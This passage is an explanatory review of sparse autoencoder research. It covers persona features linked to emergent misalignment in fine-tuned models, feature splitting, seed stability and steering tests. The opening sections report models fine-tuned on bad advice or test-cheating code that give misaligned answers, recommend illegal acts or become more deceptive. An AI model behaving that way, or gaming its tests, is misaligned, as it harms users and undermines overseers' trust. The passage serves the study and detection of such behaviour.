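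Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning would strengthen the feature. Adding only the feature's direction to the original model made it better at predicting the bad advice in every incorrect-advice dataset and worse at predicting nearly all the good advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce loss by strengthening a direction the model already has. Wang and colleagues still consider the mechanism unclear because training could also have strengthened the direction indirectly.

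### The other nine features

Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews and ironic descriptions of what not to do. The remaining three respond to fiction and first-person narration. The features affect the model differently. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features produced factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice had more active sarcasm features than those trained on subtly bad advice, and gave more absurd answers.

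Wang and colleagues compared these patterns of behaviour and found that no fine-tuned model matched the pattern of any single feature. The claim that the toxic persona feature causes emergent misalignment is therefore too strong. The feature can produce part of the behaviour and reduce a good deal of it, which is still impressive for one direction among 2.1 million.

As a detector, the feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly in the main experiments. Other experiments in the same paper show where this breaks down:

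| GPT-4o fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers in the main test | Toxic persona feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice or insecure code | Many | Much more active |
| Data with 5% bad health advice or insecure code | None | More active |
| Code that cheats on its tests | None | Somewhat more active |
| Text written by people, including harmless text | Some, along with many incoherent answers | Little change |

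Wang and colleagues interpret the second and third rows as an early warning. This is reasonable, because misaligned answers did appear when they raised the share of bad data, and the cheating model was more deceptive in other tests. But if the main test is the standard, both rows are false alarms. The last row shows that misaligned answers can also occur without the feature. Those answers were milder and almost disappeared when the researchers excluded models with too many incoherent answers, so they probably have a different cause.

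Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that triggered it, and compared models separated by a short round of fine-tuning. Their success is weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown problem after months of varied training.

### The open-weight replications

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes similar work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, which began before OpenAI published its results. The work used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The search subtracted the original model's average activation vector from the fine-tuned model's, at the last token before the answer, and looked for features whose decoder directions were similar to the difference. The original and fine-tuned models received identical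 prompts up to that point, so differences in their answers couldn't affect the result.

In each model, the search produced 200 candidate features, and a person picked ten that seemed relevant to misalignment. Llama's included features for evil characters, psychological manipulation and doing the opposite of what is normal, while Qwen's included sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. These lists look a lot like OpenAI's, which is encouraging given how different the SAEs were. The similarity also suggests that there is a family of related features, with no single feature shared by every model.

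Setting all ten features to zero significantly reduced the share of misaligned answers but didn't eliminate it. The highest cosine similarity between any of the ten and the difference vector was only 0.134 in Llama and 0.141 in Qwen. A single direction with a similarity of 0.141 can account for at most 0.141², or 2%, of the difference vector's squared length. Most of what fine-tuning changed lies elsewhere, although much of it may have nothing to do with misalignment.

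Second, Llama's ten features also became more active in a model trained on good data. Their activity rose more with bad data, but the increase with good data was surprisingly large, according to the write-up. Without the model trained on good data for comparison, a researcher would have attributed the whole increase to the bad data.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Steering with individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. They also searched a million web documents for the ones most responsible for these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These findings fit the persona account, in which the features represent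 characters from the original training text.

Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's search would have missed these because it ranked features by how much their activation increased. A model might misbehave partly because a previously active feature has become silent, so a search should also rank features by how much their activation decreased. The rotation problem fully applies to these features, so researchers should use a probe to check that the concept itself has weakened.

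### Traces outside the trained domain

Emergent misalignment also shows why text from outside the trained domain can be a bad control. Training on bad car advice changed the toxic persona feature on prompts that had nothing to do with cars. The trace was clear enough that Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned models from aligned ones using a feature's average activation on any single test prompt. Ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset worked less well. (Nearly a quarter of the 44 test prompts concern health, so they weren't outside the domain for every model.)

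The two-by-two comparison subtracts any change outside the domain as background, which here could have removed the most important result. The toxic persona feature had the tenth-largest increase on the test prompts, but only the 58th-largest on examples from the fine-tuning data. Two of the other features were among the top 1,000 on the test prompts but not on the fine-tuning data. We can't calculate the domain-specific part of these increases from ranks alone, but a search for features that changed mainly inside the domain could easily have rejected all three.

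A second fine-tuned model gives a better control. In the contract example, we could fine-tune another copy of the model on recipes, with the same format and number of training steps, and measure the same feature. "Other text" would then have to exclude both recipes and contracts.

| | Change after contract training | Change after recipe training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | +1.2 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
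| Other text | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0.6 |

Training on contracts caused most of the 0.8 change that looked like background. It changed the feature by 1.0 on contracts and by 0.6 on other text. The original figure of 0.4 is the difference between these two effects, so it correctly describes how much more the feature changed on contracts than elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how much the training changed the feature on either kind of text.

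What the difference means depends on the control model. Recipes differ from contracts in vocabulary and style as well as subject, so some of the 1.0 difference may come from legal wording. Wang and colleagues had a closer control because they also trained models on correct advice about the same subjects. Any difference between those models and the misaligned ones is unlikely to come from the subject or the question-and-answer format, so the main candidate explanation is the quality of the advice.

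## Is the concept in one feature or in several?

A concept is often spread across several features, and how many depends partly on how researchers trained the SAE. A larger dictionary can divide the concept into narrower features, a different random initialization can divide it differently, and allowing too few active features can mix it with other concepts. Researchers disagree about whether a correct division exists.

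### From "mathematics" to "algebra" and "geometry"

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 passages concern mathematics, 60 of them algebra and 40 geometry. A researcher trains three SAEs of different sizes on the same language model and counts the mathematics passages on which each feature is active. For simplicity, no two features in one dictionary are active on the same passage:

| Features in the dictionary | Mathematics passages found | Best single feature's recall | Group's recall |
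|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | "mathematics" 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 4,000 | "algebra" 54, "geometry" 37 | 54% | 91% |
| 16,000 | "equations" 30, "groups" 25, "triangles" 22, "curves" 15 | 30% | 92% |

This is feature splitting. The language model is the same in every row, so the differences in recall come from the dictionaries. Someone who looks for a mathematics feature in the largest dictionary will find one with a recall of 30%, and may wrongly conclude that the model represents mathematics badly.

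The group's high recall comes with more false alarms. If each feature is also active on 5 of the 900 other passages, and no two features are active on the same one, the "mathematics" feature has a precision of 90/95, or 95%. The group of four has a precision of 92/112, or 82%.

Splitting differs from absorption, where a general feature still exists but doesn't activate on some cases. Bricken and colleagues saw splitting in a feature for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it became three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes text.

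Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured the effect on recall in SAEs for gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. For each dictionary, they found the feature that best detects the prefix "a", then calculated its recall for several two-letter prefixes:

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
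| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, the best "a" feature missed most cases of the prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as". Separate features detected 87%, 89% and 78% of these, respectively, so the group still had high recall. The general feature reappeared in the largest dictionary, alongside features for the two-letter prefixes, so a split seen at one dictionary size may not persist at a larger one.

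### Moving features between dictionaries

Even if SAEs of different sizes divide concepts differently, one of them might have the right division. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit consists of smaller ones).

To test completeness, they moved features between GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. They called a feature from a larger SAE novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Adding a novel feature to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction. Adding any other feature usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already included nearly the same direction and the two contributions added up, so such a feature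 has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. So the smaller dictionary was incomplete, and not just coarser. (The cut-off is a rule of thumb: for two Gemma SAEs, Leask and colleagues used 0.4.)

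Some features in larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one. This fits Smith's example of an SAE that learns "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square" because training penalizes two active features more than one. To decompose such features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to describe each of the 49,152 directions.

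A feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The parts are therefore meaningful, but "Einstein" could still be a unit. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Absorption would also produce these parts. If the Einstein feature has absorbed the direction for scientists, a meta-SAE will find "scientist" inside it even if the language model has a separate direction for Einstein.

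Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On that view, "mathematics" and "algebra" can both be useful features, and neither is more real than the other.

### Too few active features

Besides dictionary size, researchers choose L0, the average number of features active per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that setting L0 below the number of concepts actually present makes features mix concepts that tend to occur together.

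Suppose contract law has direction v and formal style has direction u, perpendicular to v. Both have strength 1, and 60% of the contract-law tokens are also formal. The SAE can afford only one active feature on these tokens, with a value of 1 and decoder direction v + cu. Its average squared error is

```
error = 0.6 (1 − c)² + 0.4 c²
```

A pure contract-law feature has c = 0 and an error of 0.60. The error is lowest at c = 0.6, where it is 0.24. Training therefore tends to produce a feature that contains a lot of formal style.

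Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this on synthetic vectors built from five known concepts, with an average of two present in each vector. One concept was correlated with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the other four features each picked up some of the correlated concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, the features picked up a negative amount of that direction. Similarly, a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the direction for Harry Potter.

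In a larger test with 50 concepts and an average of 11 present, an L0 of 5 corrupted every feature. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many features were still correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training did no lasting harm, but an SAE that started at 2 never fully recovered.

Researchers can't detect the problem from reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88, so a researcher who chose the one with the lower error would reject the correct dictionary.

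Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at the decoder instead. Mixed features have components in common, so their decoder directions become more alike. In the synthetic tests, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best results when only a few features were used to detect a concept. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

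The synthetic concepts had perpendicular directions by construction. In a real model, the true directions of related concepts may be similar, so the setting with the lowest similarity isn't necessarily correct. The method's agreement with detection results on Gemma makes it more credible, but nobody knows how many concepts are truly present on a token in Gemma.

### The same data with a different seed

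A number called the seed determines an SAE's random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

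SAEs for Pythia-160M with dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. SAEs for Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Unshared features can have convincing labels. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its paired feature in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10. Someone who studied legal text with that other SAE might never have proposed that the model has this concept.

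Two SAEs can also have matching features because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection, so matches between them may overstate how reproducible the features are.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% had one in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a match in 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% above, because this study compared only decoder directions and used a different language model and smaller dictionaries.

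The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features, and removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18% against 0.44%), but removing four times as many more than makes up for this. Descriptions of unstable features tended to be about spelling, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

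The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

In TopK SAEs, allowing more active features made the dictionary less stable across seeds. This doesn't necessarily count against the advice to raise L0, because a stable dictionary can still be wrong. A low L0 produces mixtures of features that follow from correlations in the data. Those correlations are the same for every seed, so several runs could learn the same wrong features.

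Instability is a more useful warning sign than a low description score. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features' descriptions still scored well, but hardly any of the features were stable.

Training on more data makes SAE features more reproducible, but only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on few tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. Even fully trained SAEs can share less than half of their features, so 29% may be fairly close to the maximum achievable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of features were still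 unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, no amount of data will determine which one an SAE learns.

Many unstable features don't reappear individually, but together they span much the same subspace in every run. The SAE may be dividing that subspace differently each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability with synthetic concepts in a 32-dimensional space. Most concepts had their own directions, but 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the separate concepts almost perfectly, while features for the concepts in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

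### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts seem to need a plane. In several language models, the activation vectors for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. If the days are evenly spaced and the circle has a radius of 1, these are the readings along the direction for Monday:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

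Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along this direction, so it can't tell them apart, and no other single direction can capture how near all seven days are to one another. Two directions locate every day exactly. Leaving aside the offset b, an SAE needs three decoder directions to reach every point on the circle, because its activations can't be negative. Alternatively, it can have a separate feature for each day, with a threshold of, say, 0.8 so that the Monday feature doesn't activate on Tuesday.

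Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study these two solutions in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A manifold is a smooth shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or a curved sheet. An SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of features reconstructs all of it, and tiles it if each feature covers only one part. They call the intermediate case dilution, where many overlapping features are active and no small group is sufficient.

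They first checked that such shapes affect the output of Llama 3.1 8B. Besides days, they found curved arrangements for colours, temperatures and ages. When they gradually moved an activation vector from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the output words changed smoothly, so the circle is more than a way of plotting the data.

Next, they trained five types of SAE on one layer of this model. For each manifold, they added features one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group explained. This share kept growing well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution. Individual features covered local stretches of the manifold. On the manifold for years, some features were active every ten years because they responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the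 decade. The group as a whole represents the year, so it would be wrong to call any one of these features "the year feature".

If this picture is right, SAEs trained with different seeds should often learn different features. One SAE could learn three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane that represents the days of the week, and another could learn three that are rotated by 60 degrees from those. Both sets can add up to any point on the circle, but the highest cosine similarity between them is 0.5. By the usual threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs share none of these features, although they represent the same plane.

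The picture also implies that steering with one feature will often work badly. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Adding the Tuesday direction to a Monday vector gives (1.62, 0.78), which points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as long as any vector on the circle. To reach Tuesday, a researcher would also have to remove the Monday direction.

It's unclear how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from manifolds. The unstable features in GPT-2 mostly respond to substrings, punctuation and the like, which don't much resemble days or temperatures. Spelling may also have a curved geometry, but the shared subspaces alone don't show that.

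Finding the group is harder than finding a feature. One obvious method is to cluster features with similar decoder directions, but the Monday and Thursday directions on the circle are almost opposite. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to the record of which features are active together:

```
p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )
```

Here s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, and the first sum runs over pairs of features. The term h_i accounts for how often feature i is active. J_ij measures how strongly two features tend to be active together or apart, after accounting for all the other features. Features that jointly capture a manifold tend to be active together, while those that tile it tend to be active separately, so a strong J_ij of either sign suggests that the two features belong together.

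In a small test of nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures, this method separated the groups clearly, but decoder similarity did not. On a full dictionary, the method recovered some known manifolds and found a new one, for degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the pattern.

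### Matching a label to a coalition

A researcher who already has labelled examples can search for the group directly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* does this with a method called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. The data are images: the SAEs decompose the vectors of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and people have labelled the pictures with attributes. The steps would also work for text:

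1. Choose the feature whose activity best matches the labelled examples, with more weight on precision than on recall.
2. Set aside the labelled examples on which it is active.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the remaining ones, and add it to the coalition.
4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the coalition's F1 score.

The coalition counts as active when any of its members is active. In the 16,000-feature dictionary from the mathematics example, where each feature has 5 false alarms, "equations" alone has an F1 score of 0.44. Adding "groups", "triangles" and "curves" in turn raises the score to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.87.

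Coalitions matched the labels better than single features did throughout the image experiments, but the paper's own example shows a limit of the method. An SAE might split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. A coalition that is active when either feature is active would also respond to a striped wing or a plain belly, although "striped belly" requires both. The method suits a concept that has split into kinds, like mathematics, better than one composed of several properties.

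To check that a match isn't a coincidence, the paper also uses pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. The coalition for the new attribute should become active and the one for the old attribute inactive. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on these pairs, so the paper recommends a moderate size. It is an open question whether the same holds for language models.

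### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg think the pessimism about single features goes too far. Their theory assumes that every activation vector is a sum of a few atomic directions, at most K, from a very large set. If texts combine these atoms in enough different ways, a dictionary with fewer directions than the full set of atoms that still describes every vector exactly must use at least 2K directions on some texts.

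No real SAE has enough features for all the atoms, so the theory also needs to explain what a small dictionary learns. According to Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, an SAE with a suitable L0 finds the most common atoms first, and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. Splitting is then a stage that occurs as dictionary size increases. An SAE with one feature available for pets learns a general "pet" feature. With two, it learns "pet dog" and "pet cat", and no feature responds to pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". The prefix "a" followed this pattern.

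The theory makes predictions that could have failed. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was usually near zero and never above 15%.

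These results are impressive for a view that many researchers had dismissed, but they come from two embedding models, and Peng and colleagues say the next test is on activations inside ordinary language models. They also use the features of their largest SAE as proxies for the atoms, so their examples of mixed features separating assume that this dictionary is roughly correct. The "a" feature was no longer lost when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest ones. That supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about L0 and suggests that dictionary size wasn't the main cause of the splitting.

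The results on seeds only partly fit the theory. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features were shared by all nine SAEs and the rarest by none, as expected if common atoms come first. But many unshared features were active more often than shared ones, so frequency can't fully explain which features are shared.

Peng and colleagues respond to the manifold argument by pointing out that atoms can also produce curved shapes. If the atoms for neighbouring dates tend to be active together, the activation vectors will form a curve even when the atoms' directions are unrelated. Small sets of their features reproduced the shapes for dates and colours. Bhalla and colleagues also recover shapes from groups of features, so this result fits both accounts.

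Other researchers try to make dictionaries stable by design. Gerasimov and colleagues describe some methods that tie each decoder direction to examples in the data, and others that train the features in a fixed order of importance. In their own work, they pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did comparably well on standard tests. That training also moved some features back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

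The accounts would treat a feature that is active on "Tuesday" quite differently:

| Work | What would count as a real unit | The "Tuesday" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | A member of a unique, complete and atomic set, which SAEs have not found | Useful at some dictionary sizes |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | A feature that reappears across seeds, or the subspace that unstable features share | Credible if other runs find it |
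| Bhalla and colleagues | The whole shape, with the group of features that covers it | One tile of the week |
| *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* | The coalition that best matches a human label | Enough for "Tuesday", too little for "day of the week" |
| Peng and colleagues | An atom that larger dictionaries keep finding | Real if it persists as the dictionary grows |

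Days of the week are a poor test of the last two views of geometry, because there are only seven days and seven features could fit either view. A continuous concept such as temperature would be a better test. If temperature consists of atoms, its features should stabilize as the dictionary grows, provided that enough of them can be active at once. If SAEs tile a curve, larger dictionaries should keep dividing it into smaller pieces, with boundaries that change from seed to seed.

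## What evidence would justify crediting one feature?

A claim that one feature represents a concept is justified if the feature detects the concept well and passes two further tests. Changing the feature should change the model's output in the way expected for that concept, with little other effect. The feature should also outperform alternatives that need less compute, such as a probe. Few features have passed both tests.

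### Removing a feature and adding one

Ablation, which removes a feature, and steering, which usually strengthens it, are the same operation with different settings. The researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, replaces the feature's value z_f with a chosen value c, decodes the result, adds back the reconstruction error and lets the remaining layers continue from there. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this on every token. Nearly everything cancels:

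```
x′ = x̂ + (c − z_f) d_f + (x − x̂) = x + (c − z_f) d_f
```

Here d_f is the feature's decoder direction. Ablation sets c to zero, so if the feature's value on a token is 6, ablation subtracts 6d_f. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, so the test must use texts that activate the feature.

Some studies, including *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), leave out the error term, so the model also loses everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The fair comparison is then with the unedited reconstruction, because the edited model differs from the original in both the feature edit and the missing error term.

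Removing a feature tests whether the model needs it for a behaviour, and adding it tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Each result has more than one explanation:

| Test | The output changes | The output doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model was using something that the feature supplied on these texts | The model doesn't use it here, or other features supply the same information |
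| Addition | The direction can produce the behaviour at this strength | Later layers ignore the direction, or the strength was too low |

Other features can hide the effect of removing one. Suppose a later layer causes the model to recommend a lawyer whenever the activation vector extends at least 5 units along the contract-law direction, and three features each contribute 4 units. Removing any one of them leaves 8 units, so the model still recommends a lawyer. Removing all three leaves 0, and the model no longer does. Researchers who only ablate features one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the three matters.

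Neither test shows that a feature carries only this concept. The mixed feature from the L0 example has the decoder direction v + 0.6u, where v represents contract law and u represents formal style. Adding it produces more contract-law text and removing it produces less, as with a pure contract-law feature. The researcher has to measure formal style as well to notice that it also changes.

Setting a feature to zero is also a crude way to remove one concept from it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a gentler method, which multiplies each value by one minus the estimated probability that it came from the target concept. If a value of 5 has an estimated 75% probability of coming from sports news, it drops to 1.25. The paper scored each removal by how far accuracy fell on the target concept, minus the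 average fall on the other concepts. Editing SAE features was more precise than editing the language model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons with the gentler method, but in only 19 of 40 with zeroing. These edits covered sets of features. Similarly, if zeroing a single feature damages several abilities, the feature probably contributed to all of them.

### Strengths that no text produces

Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers because papers scale them differently. A strength of 5 can mean five times the feature's own maximum activation. Arad and colleagues instead multiply the strength by the largest activation of any feature on the prompt. If that activation is 200, and the feature being steered never exceeds 20 on ordinary text, a strength of 1 adds ten times the feature's maximum.

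The later layers then receive activation vectors unlike any they would get from text, so their response may reveal little about the feature's usual role. Arad and colleagues give the example of a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength has no visible effect on the model's writing, but at high strength the model writes "school" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Even a feature that steers well, such as one for hair in layer 22, makes the model write only "hair" when the strength is too high.

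It therefore helps to test several steering strengths, starting within the range the feature reaches on real text. An effect that appears there and grows steadily as strength increases is better evidence than one that appears only at ten times the natural maximum. The test also needs to add random directions of the same length as a control, which Ma and colleagues left out.

Testing all features at the same steering strength is also unfair. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, used a single strength for its SAE features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature, using one set of prompts to choose the strength and another to score it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity of a feature's decoder direction to its neighbours partly predicts how much strength the feature needs, with absolute rank correlations of up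 to 0.546. On Qwen3-8B, this similarity predicted whether a feature could steer at all, but not which of the working features needed more strength. A failed steering test at one strength is therefore weak evidence against a feature.

### Features that detect without driving

The "primary" feature is a good detector that barely affects the output in a useful way. To find such cases in bulk, Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of its most activating tokens that also appear among the 20 output tokens its decoder direction most promotes. The output score measures what happens after the neutral prompt "In my experience," when they amplify the feature:

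```
P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability
output score = P after amplification − P before
```

The output score uses whichever of the 20 promoted tokens ranks highest. If that token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.61 and it becomes the most likely next token, the score is about 0.61.

They scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. The hair feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, so the texts that activate it would not suggest the label "hair".

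Removing the features with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the total, made steering clearly more successful, while removing random features made no difference. But this measure of success counted how often the model wrote the tokens the feature promotes, which is close to what the output score already measures. The evidence from *AxBench*, discussed below, is more independent.

A low output score doesn't prove that a feature is useless to the model, because the test uses one prompt and covers only the next token. A feature in a middle layer might help the model work out whether a contract is void without making any particular legal word more likely.

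### Does a clear label predict good steering?

Even if features that detect a concept well often steer the model poorly, SAEs with more interpretable features might still be better for steering overall. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three language models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 3B), five types of SAE and six sparsity levels, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

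To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe features from examples and then predict which new passages would activate them. To measure steering, they took 100 labelled features from each SAE, chose the best of six steering strengths on five instructions, and scored the result on five others. The scoring follows *AxBench*, where a judge gives 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them, such as endless repetition of "hair", scores 0 overall.

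Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298 across all 4,005 pairs of SAEs. Apart from a correction for ties, τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Choosing the more interpretable of two SAEs would therefore also give the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54, and had disappeared by about 520 active features. Each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, so the figures for individual levels are uncertain.

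Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the most likely next token. This method doesn't use the feature's supposed meaning, yet it raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. Among the selected features, the correlation τ fell to 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.22. The abstract describes the correlation as vanishing and sometimes turning negative, but none of the negative subgroup values was statistically significant, and the correlation for TopK SAEs remained clearly positive at 0.47.

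The abstract's figure of a 52.52% improvement over Arad and colleagues' output score is also misleading, because it is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected features. Computed from the average scores, the improvement is 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models. Some of this improvement may come from the selection procedure, which tries several groups of features and keeps the one that steers best.

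The study shows that a high interpretability score for an SAE is only weak evidence that its features steer the model well. Because it compares whole SAEs, it can't show whether the clearest features within one SAE steer better than the others.

### Steering one concept and changing others

Most steering tests measure only the intended concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) also measured concepts that should have stayed the same. They generated 382,884 training sentences from a grammar, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and subject (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

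The features looked well separated as detectors, since most responded to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and probes limited to a set number of features kept improving as that number rose to at least ten.

For steering, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept, set it to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the model's last layer to read off the changes. They summarised the result as

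```
selectivity = |change in target| / sum of |changes| in other concepts
```

The changes are in log-probability, and the sum covers every value of the other concepts. For a positive-sentiment feature, there are eight such values (two for voice, two for tense and four for subject). With ReLU SAEs trained on nearly uncorrelated concepts, average selectivity was 0.30 in Pythia and 0.25 in Gemma. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, so each of the eight is on average half the size of the intended effect. Some features had a selectivity above 1.

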